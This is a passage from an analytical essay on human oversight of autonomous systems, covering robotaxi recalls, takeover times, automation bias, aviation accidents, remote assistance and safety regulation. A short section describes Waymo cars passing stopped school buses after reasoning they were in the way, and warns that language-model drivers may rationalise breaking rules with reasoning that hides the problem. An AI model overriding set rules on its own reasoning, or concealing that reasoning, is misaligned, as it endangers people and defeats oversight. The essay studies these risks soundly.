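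Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report by Waymo on what is probably the same crash. It happened in Austin at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury. The other driver had entered the junction because an officer told them to. Waymo recorded that its car was within its operational design domain, so a monitor that checked only for departures from the domain would not have detected a problem.

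The car had recognised both the officer and the signal, which Harel and colleagues expected to be the hard part. But it did not retain the instruction while a lorry passed, whereas most drivers would remember it without thinking. Now that engineers know about this failure, they can write a rule for it, for example that an order to stop holds until someone cancels it. Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and, according to The Straits Times, finished on 6 November.

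### Models that reason in language

School buses, traffic cones and police officers are familiar objects, so a larger catalogue of objects would not have prevented these failures. Some developers think that general knowledge would prevent such failures. Companies including Waymo and Nvidia have published research on driving models built on language models. Such a model uses camera images to produce a path for the car, and may first describe the scene and work through it in words. Its training includes a huge amount of text as well as driving, so it may cover situations that no car in the fleet has met.

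The traffic break that the Waymo car tried to pass shows the appeal of this idea. In a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the journalist Mack Hogan recalls that he had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one on a Californian freeway. He was confused, but he knew enough about the police to guess that the officer didn't want to be passed, so he stayed behind. A model that has read about traffic breaks, or that knows as much about the police as Hogan did, might reach the same conclusion.

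If that works, it undermines the assumption that every hazard needs its own fix. Suppose general knowledge lets a car handle 90% of the rare hazards correctly the first time it meets them. Dangerous surprises in the city with 100,000 hazards would then come once every million miles instead of once every 100,000, before the engineers had fixed anything. The fleet would have to drive about 23 billion miles to get the same improvement by fixing hazards one at a time.

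Koopman doubts that autonomous systems can recognise and handle what they were not prepared for. He grants that people have edge cases too, but thinks they get by because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate, or at least sense that something is wrong and slow down to gain time. Machine learning, he writes, has no common sense and is uneven at best at faking it. He therefore considers remote assistants essential for now, but adds that getting a car to ask for their help at the right moment is far from a solved problem. His judgement is about machine learning in general, and it may not hold for long because language models have improved so quickly. He does not measure how a driving model that reasons in language copes with rare events.

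The recalls suggest a more specific worry. Waymo's software had the rule about stopping for school buses, but it passed them because it concluded that the car was in the way. A model that reasons more freely will draw more conclusions of this kind, and some will be plausible reasons to break a rule that should have held. As with other language models, its written reasoning may not reveal the problem.

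A language model can also be too slow. If it takes two seconds to describe a mattress in the road, a car at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in that time. Developers can reduce both risks by leaving emergency braking to a fast, simple controller and allowing the language model only to make the car more cautious. But this arrangement gives up part of the benefit. When an officer waves a car through a red light, the car has to be less cautious than the rule requires, and it would keep waiting if the model could only add caution.

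### What result would settle the question

A developer's demonstration can't establish whether a system can handle situations it wasn't prepared for, because the developer may have picked the cases or trained the system on them. In a fair test, independent testers would write the situations after the developer has frozen the software. Each dangerous situation should be paired with a similar but harmless one, so that a self-driving car can't pass by stopping for everything. For example, a worker holding up a stop sign could be paired with a student wearing one on a T-shirt. The testers would record whether the car acted correctly, and whether it slowed down or asked for help when it was unsure.

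A test of how a car handles situations it was not prepared for need not be very large. If the car handles 300 of them without a dangerous mistake, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than 1% of similar situations. This result covers only situations like those the testers thought of, and the testers would have to replace each situation after using it, because developers could then train the car on it.

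Evidence from the road could include situations that testers didn't imagine. Suppose a company took a new model into cities where it had never driven, and independent reviewers counted the dangerous situations it mishandled the first time it met them. If Koopman is right, the count per million miles would start high and fall slowly as engineers fixed each problem. If general knowledge is enough to handle unfamiliar situations, the count would be low from the first weeks, before engineers had fixed any local problems. For this comparison, companies would have to publish their mileage and the unexpected situations their cars met, including those in which nobody was hurt.

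## Whether people can judge the system and step in in time

Until independent tests show that cars can handle unfamiliar situations, companies and regulators will keep relying on people to catch mistakes. A person can rescue a failing system only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_act < t_harm.

A person can prevent the harm only if the total time they need to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and correct it is shorter than the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. A driver who needs one second for each step can avoid an obstacle five seconds away, but not if it is only two seconds away.

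### Harder work with less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can lengthen all three steps. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which are often the rare and difficult ones, and lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

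An experienced plant operator changes the output in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. If the output then starts to swing during an emergency, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last correction. Operators also need time to learn what state a process is in. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to take over immediately doesn't have that time.

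Noticing the problem may be harder still. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring, and then asks who will notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also compensate for a fault, hiding it until compensation is no longer possible, so she wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

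Training is only a partial remedy, because nobody can program a simulator with an unknown fault. Trainers can instead teach general strategies for diagnosing problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they rarely intervene. Bainbridge's paper is a short review with no experiment of its own, but other researchers have measured several of the effects she describes.

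### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of drivers taking back control from an automated car. Across 520 sets of results, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a visible hazard. A car at 15 m/s travels about 41 metres in that time.

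The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers take longer when they have longer. Comparisons within the same experiments show what else matters:

| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Sound added to a visual warning, or used instead of it (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |
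| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A warning instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |

The overall average takeover time is probably too optimistic for unforeseen situations. The car gave a warning in 486 of the 520 sets of results, but a car that hasn't detected a problem can't warn the driver about it. Many experiments also tested drivers repeatedly, which made them faster, whereas a driver on the road meets an unforeseen situation for the first time. And the average leaves out drivers who never reacted, because they had no takeover time.

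Crashes depend mainly on the slowest drivers. As an illustration, if takeover times followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve stretched towards long times) with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, about 1 driver in 140 would need more than seven seconds' notice. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish how much notice is safe, because they measured how quickly drivers responded and not how well, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Some drivers in a hurry reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

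### Following a machine that is wrong

Even someone who can react quickly must first notice that the machine is wrong. Paul Robinette and colleagues studied this with a simulated fire in a 2016 Georgia Tech paper, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot then directed them to an unfamiliar exit at the back instead of the marked exit they had entered through.

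*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. The team also tried smaller variants. Robinette told the radio station WUSF in 2016 that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot in total, so 11 of the 16 people in the variants must have done so. Some of them followed it after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Some people still obeyed when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

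These results differ from those of the virtual-world experiment, in which people who had seen the robot make mistakes tended to refuse its help. According to Georgia Tech, the team suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But following it wasn't obviously foolish, since a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room can still have the correct locations of the fire exits. The experiment also didn't compare the robot with a human guide or a temporary sign, so it can't show that people trust robots in particular too much.

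Wagner, one of the team, cautions in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers can't assume people in a real emergency will behave as they do in a laboratory. He also warns that a robot may lead people to an exit that no longer exists if someone has closed off part of the building since the robot received its map.

Automation bias also appears without smoke or alarms. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the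 gauges were reliable.

Experience helps people catch a system's mistakes, but even experienced people miss many of them. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

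### Explanations and displays of confidence

Designers often try to improve people's judgement by showing how confident a system is or why it reached its answer. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested both in 2020 by asking people to predict strangers' incomes with help from a model. People who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, so their trust was better calibrated. But their decisions were no more accurate, because they had little information that the model lacked. Explanations of individual predictions did not improve calibration.

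Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was correct. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a clear difference. The combination tended to do best when people were better at the task than the AI, which is encouraging for unforeseen situations if people do handle them better.

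People also judge a system partly by how it moves. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside a software agent. The agent reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it found. It either swept the grid in rows, wandered at random, or went straight from one odd circle to the next, which looked much like wandering. People trusted capable agents more, but they also gave higher ratings to agents whose movements they could follow. People may therefore trust an orderly but inaccurate machine more than they should.

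A display of the car's confidence can also mislead drivers in unforeseen situations, because neural networks can be overconfident about unfamiliar objects. A driver who adjusts her trust to match the display may then rely on the car just when she should take over.

### Uber's test car and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety driver to catch its mistakes. Herzberg was crossing a dark road with a bicycle. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, the software discarded its record of her previous movements, so it never predicted her path correctly.

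The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The safety driver therefore got an audible warning only about 0.2 seconds before impact, less than half the time an attentive person needs to respond. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, mostly at her phone.

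The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for not guarding against complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked recordings of its drivers. If Bainbridge is right, even a conscientious driver would probably have struggled to stay alert on a familiar route with little to do.

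In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the pilots were alert and tried to save the aircraft. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic function called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a familiar problem with the trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down, and counter it within about four seconds.

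In a 2019 review of these assumptions, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the unwanted trim movement on its own. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems was the real one. A congressional inquiry later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

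Knowing the right response wasn't enough either. Before the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to cut off the electric trim, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew did so. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air.

### Four conditions for remote assistance

Koopman thinks the safety of remote assistance depends on four conditions:

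- The car has to know when to ask, which is the unsolved problem of detecting novelty.
- The assistant has to understand the scene. The live view may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground has tripped or been hit, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds, and company policy may not let the assistant move the car.
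- The assistant must rarely make mistakes. If the car asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it can't be expected to correct the assistant.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation tested these conditions by cutting power to about a third of San Francisco and turning off traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

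Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog developed, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 known cases of cars stopped in junctions. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that at least one call was on hold for 53 minutes. One city supervisor said that stalled cars had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning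 substation, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). Waymo accepted responsibility for the communication failures, but its lawyer had earlier refused to say how many cars stalled, calling the number a trade secret.

The cars requested help when they needed it. If anything, they requested it too often, because they sought confirmation at junctions they were already programmed to cross. The assistants' understanding of the scene is harder to assess. Bryant Walker Smith points out in a commentary for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to free the blocking cars first. An assistant who helps each car separately may not see which cars those are.

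The clearest failure was that people did not respond in time. CBS News reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). If 100 requests arrive every minute and each takes a minute to handle, 70 assistants fall behind by 30 requests a minute.

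The assistants may also have lost contact with some cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, blames a rule requiring the cars to have a 5G connection, and thinks they could have pulled over without one. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Hiring more assistants would shorten the backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them.

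None of these accounts shows how often the assistants gave wrong answers that day, but a few weeks later an assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus's signals were off.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Making one decision for the whole fleet worked better than answering thousands of separate requests. Waymo also updated the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they would need less confirmation. This shortens the queue of requests but leaves more decisions to the car's software, which has to identify correctly which requests it can safely skip.

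The changes did not stop cars from stalling. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars added to gridlock on the Fourth of July, and that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Later that month, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

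### When people did save the system

Accident reports give a one-sided picture of human intervention, because there is often nothing to investigate when someone prevents an accident. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes engineers' tendency to see variation in human performance as a liability, and argues that training, procedures and automation would rarely work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances.

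In October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its sensor units sent false readings. The flight-control computers had a filter for bad readings, but its designers hadn't allowed for two bursts of them 1.2 seconds apart. The computers twice pushed the nose down sharply, and more than 100 people were injured. The pilots regained control each time, then diverted and landed. Australian investigators found that they had responded quickly and appropriately. The aircraft lost about 650 feet in the first dive. At cruising height the pilots had enough height to recover, but just before landing they might not have had time.

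The day before the first 737 MAX crash, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew eventually cut off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. The next day's crew did not find that solution. Recovery was possible, but Boeing was wrong to assume that every crew would manage it.

A person may also prevent harm from a system's error by declining to act on what it reports. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he had a second source of information and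 general knowledge about how a nuclear war would probably start. What is known of his reasoning comes largely from his own account.

### When intervention works

Bainbridge would divide the work between people and machines according to how fast things can go wrong. A failure that can do harm within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the process. People can take over if the process can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Between these extremes, they may gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

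A robotaxi has to brake for a mattress in the road by itself because a remote assistant couldn't respond in time, but a person can decide how it should get around a blocked street. Designers can leave more decisions to people by slowing the car down, using longer-range sensors, or finding it a safe place to wait. Stopping gives the assistant time to decide only if the car isn't blocking an ambulance.

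The person also needs a warning that doesn't depend on the component that has failed. Uber's driver got her warning from the same software that had misclassified the pedestrian, while the Qantas pilots felt the aircraft dive and Petrov could check the radar. A camera that detects when a safety driver looks away provides a similar check on the driver.

Companies can find out whether people will cope by rehearsing emergencies with them. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman proposes a full-scale emergency drill for robotaxis in San Francisco. Every three years, American airports have to hold a similar drill for a plane crash. These drills reveal mistakes that nobody would think to simulate, such as a wrong telephone number for a hospital, and one in San Francisco might have revealed the 53-minute wait. The drill has to involve many cars at once, because robotaxis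 with the same software may all fail together.

Finally, interventions have to prevent more harm than they cause. Suppose a car makes one dangerous decision in 10,000 and a supervisor catches half of them. If the supervisor also turns one good decision in 5,000 into a dangerous one, the rate of dangerous decisions rises from 1 to about 2.5 in 10,000. To lower the rate, the supervisor has to spoil fewer than one good decision in 20,000. If the car improves to one dangerous decision in a million, that limit becomes one in two million, and the supervisor will have had even less practice.

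## What is required in road vehicles, aircraft, medicine and weapons

Regulators differ enormously in how rare they require dangerous errors to be before people may depend on a machine. An aircraft manufacturer must show that each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an eye-screening device that had missed about one in eight of the diseased patients in its trial. Both decisions are defensible, because people cannot escape from a falling aircraft, whereas a patient whom the device misses can have another test the following year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no test at all.

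How much assurance is enough depends heavily on what happens when the machine does nothing. It also depends on how many people one error can kill, whether someone has time to correct it, what people lose while they wait for better evidence, and whether the people at risk have consented. Airline passengers choose to fly, but pedestrians haven't agreed to share the road with robotaxis, and civilians near a battlefield have no say about the weapons used there.

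| | Failure rate demanded | Is there a safe stop? | May the system change in service? | Time for a person to intervene | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | No binding figure in the US or UK; the EU suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Usually, by pulling over | Yes, through software updates | Seconds while moving, often minutes once stopped | The maker in the US, with state permits; public authorities in the UK and EU |
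| Airliners | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | No, only a landing | Only through approved changes | Seconds near the ground, longer at cruising height | Aviation authorities |
| Medical devices | No general figure; targets vary by device | A screening device can withhold a result, but a ventilator can't stop | Yes, within a plan the regulator has authorised | Seconds or minutes for life support, weeks for screening | The FDA in the US |
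| Weapons | No figure in international law | Usually, by holding fire | US policy requires new testing | Seconds in missile defence, days for a planned strike | The state that will use them |

### When two sensors disagree

The value of a safe stop is clearest when two sensors contradict each other. Suppose a car has a camera and a laser scanner. Each misses one obstacle in 1,000, and each reports an obstacle in one of every 1,000 empty scenes. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both sensors miss, which is one in a million if their errors are independent. But it also brakes unnecessarily in about two of every 1,000 empty scenes. This is often acceptable because the car can slow down, pull over and call for help, although sudden braking may cause a collision from behind.

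A weapon can use the opposite rule and fire only if both sensors report a military target, because letting a tank escape is usually better than destroying a bus. With the same error rates, the weapon would wrongly attack about one harmless object in a million and fail to fire at about two real targets in 1,000.

Neither rule suits an aircraft's flight controls, because the aircraft can crash if they push the nose down when they shouldn't or fail to do so when they should. Designers often add a third sensor and have the controls follow the majority. If each sensor has an error rate of *p*, the probability that two or more are wrong is about 3*p*². When *p* is one in a thousand, both kinds of error fall to roughly three in a million.

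All these figures are based on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which was false for an Airbus A320 in 2008. Before a test flight from Perpignan in France, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the airflow. During the flight, water froze inside two of the three sensors and they stuck at similar angles, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third. When the crew slowed down to check the stall protection, it didn't work as they expected, and all seven people on board died. Investigators also criticised the crew for improvising the check at low altitude.

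An aircraft can fly without some of its functions. Boeing's revised trim function on the 737 MAX, for example, compares two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree too much.

Life-support devices, like aircraft, have to keep working when their sensors become unreliable. If a ventilator's pressure and flow sensors disagree, the machine has to keep the patient breathing, so it may switch to a fixed pattern of breaths and sound an alarm. An automated insulin pump that loses reliable glucose readings can return to a preset dose. Both fallbacks are worse than normal treatment and depend on someone responding, but stopping the device would put patients in more danger.

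Holding fire isn't always safe either. If one sensor on a warship detects an incoming missile and another detects nothing, firing may bring down an airliner, but waiting may get the crew killed. How much assurance a system needs therefore depends more on what inaction would do in the situation at hand than on whether the system is a car or a weapon.

### Road vehicles

The United States has no federal driving test for autonomous cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well the software drives. NHTSA can investigate once vehicles are on the road and demand a recall. A company can apply for an exemption to leave out required equipment, such as a brake pedal, and the exemption normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, so California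 could bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 without waiting for a federal decision.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles need government authorisation before use, and a named company is responsible for how they drive. The Act calls for safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for passenger services before then.

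Many countries, though not the United States, accept vehicle approvals under shared United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, specifies numerically how a careful driver would react when another vehicle cuts in. This model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Testers can calculate in which cut-ins this driver would avoid a collision and check that the automated car does at least as well. If the human driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself.

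The model makes "careful" testable when another vehicle cuts in, but it doesn't cover interpreting a police officer's wave. A broader draft UN regulation for automated driving relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on audits, tests and monitoring in service. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the responsible UN forum, which scheduled a vote for June.

The European Union comes closest to naming a failure rate. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly three times the European limit. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, using driving alone, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at that speed.

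#### As safe as a careful driver, or safer on average

In advising the British government, the Law Commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland considered several possible standards for self-driving vehicles, including "as safe as a competent and careful human driver" and "safer than the average human driver". Suppose average drivers injure four people per million miles and careful drivers injure two. A robotaxi that injures three would meet the average-driver standard but not the careful-driver standard.

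Supporters of using the average point out that this robotaxi would still prevent one injury in four, and that a regulator who waited for the stricter standard would be accepting those injuries in the meantime.

Supporters of the careful-driver standard reply that the law doesn't let people drive carelessly just because others drive worse. In court, an above-average annual record wouldn't excuse a driver who went through a red light. Koopman has made this argument about computer drivers, and he also objects that an average can hide a transfer of risk, for instance from passengers to pedestrians. A new fleet that saved ten drunk drivers but killed five children at crossings would improve the average.

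Careful drivers' performance is hard to measure because accident statistics don't separate them from other drivers. In 2022, Waymo compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 16 situations reconstructed from fatal crashes in which another road user had started the conflict, the model driver avoided 10 crashes and the software avoided 12. The study was small, run by the company itself, and limited to crashes that humans had already had, but it suggests that Waymo's cars may meet the careful-driver standard in familiar kinds of emergency.

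At Waymo's reported injury rates, the two standards now lead to different conclusions mainly about particular acts. A fleet can injure far fewer people than careful drivers do and still drive past a stopped school bus, which a careful driver wouldn't do. Under the average standard, a regulator has little reason to intervene until a child gets hurt. Regulators have used both, allowing the fleet to operate because of its record and demanding recalls because of what individual cars did. That seems the right combination, since a low average injury rate is weak evidence that a company can correct a known fault.

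### Aircraft

The billion-hour target has a simple origin. European certification guidance starts from the historical record, in which airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these involved failures of the aircraft's systems. Its writers then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the risk equally among them:

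10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Less serious failures may happen more often. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, which might kill a few people or leave the crew struggling to cope. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Under these targets, a passenger's hourly risk would be of a similar order in an aircraft and an automated car. The aviation target applies to each failure condition separately, and 100 of them add up to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the same number as the European figure for deaths per hour of automated driving. But one aircraft failure can kill hundreds of people at once, and the aviation figure leaves out accidents in which every system worked as designed.

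That omission matters most for unforeseen situations. Engineers can measure how often a pump or a sensor breaks and combine the rates to estimate how often several parts will fail together. They can't use this method to estimate how often the aircraft will meet a situation its designers misunderstood. They also don't usually assign a failure probability to software. Under the industry standard DO-178C, they follow a stricter development process when an error could do more harm. For the most critical software, they have to trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in it.

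A neural network doesn't fit this process. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed an approach called learning assurance. Applicants would define the conditions in which the network will work, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and check that the network performs just as well on data it hasn't seen. The approach still depends on someone listing the relevant conditions.

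EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. In November 2025, the agency published its first proposal to turn this work into formal guidance for aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, meant for models that engineers train before certification and then freeze. The US Federal Aviation Administration likewise distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. A frozen model can still encounter new situations, but it remains the same model that the authorities examined.

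Some certified aircraft already have more conventional autonomous systems. Garmin's Autoland, which American authorities first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot becomes incapacitated. Its first use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when it landed a small aircraft near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots were conscious and chose to leave it in control. Autoland cannot bring an aircraft to a safe stop in the air, but its task is narrow. In the emergency it was designed for, there may be nobody else able to fly the aircraft, so an authority can reasonably accept a higher risk from it than from a system that flies every day.

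### Medical devices

Medical regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits, so they don't hold every device to the same failure rate. A false alarm from a skin-cancer test leads to a biopsy, while a ventilator fault can kill within minutes. Updates are a further problem for devices that use machine learning. If a manufacturer had to seek approval again every time it retrained a model, patients might keep getting results from an outdated version, but the evidence the FDA examined might no longer apply if the manufacturer could change the model freely.

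When a manufacturer submits a medical device to the FDA, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without another application, as long as the device stays within its intended use. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

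For example, a company might plan to retrain a heart monitor every six months. It would commit to testing each version on the same protected set of recordings and releasing it only if it missed no more dangerous rhythms than the old one. American robotaxi companies face less strict requirements. After Waymo's August 2025 update changed how its cars predicted other road users, some of the cars drove past stopped school buses. A published plan might have forced Waymo to state its release tests in advance, but those tests would have caught the fault only if one had included a car waiting behind a bus.

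The eye-screening device originally called IDx-DR is one example of an authorised autonomous device. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage caused by diabetes, and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. In a trial published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it at ten American primary care sites. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy, and analysed complete results from 819. Clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. An independent reading centre judged which patients had retinopathy, using more detailed images than the device received.

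The device correctly identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease, against a target of 85%, and 90.7% of those without it, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% interval for the first result ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could be slightly below the target.

If 100 patients out of 1,000 have the disease, a device with these rates would find 87, miss 13, and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. This is acceptable largely because the device can return no result if the photographs are poor, and a specialist examines everyone it refers. Its authorisation also specifies which patients and which camera it may be used with, much like a car's operational design domain.

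Patients with an unforeseen problem get less protection. The device looks for diabetic damage and isn't designed to find glaucoma or a tumour, which an eye doctor might notice during the same visit. A patient who gets a negative result may conclude that her eyes are healthy. The trial measured how well the device detected diabetic damage, but it couldn't measure the harm this misunderstanding would do.

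### Directive 3000.09

The organisation that wants a weapon usually also decides whether it is safe enough. American policy comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each shot.

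The January 2023 update left the core of the policy unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego summarised its safeguards as requiring weapons to work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow someone to terminate an engagement and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them (Gallego, 2026). If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

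Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials review it before development and again before deployment. Exempt weapons include some supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks and don't target people. Officials can also waive the review for urgent military needs. It is hard to judge how demanding the review is. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The Pentagon has since disclosed little about individual reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

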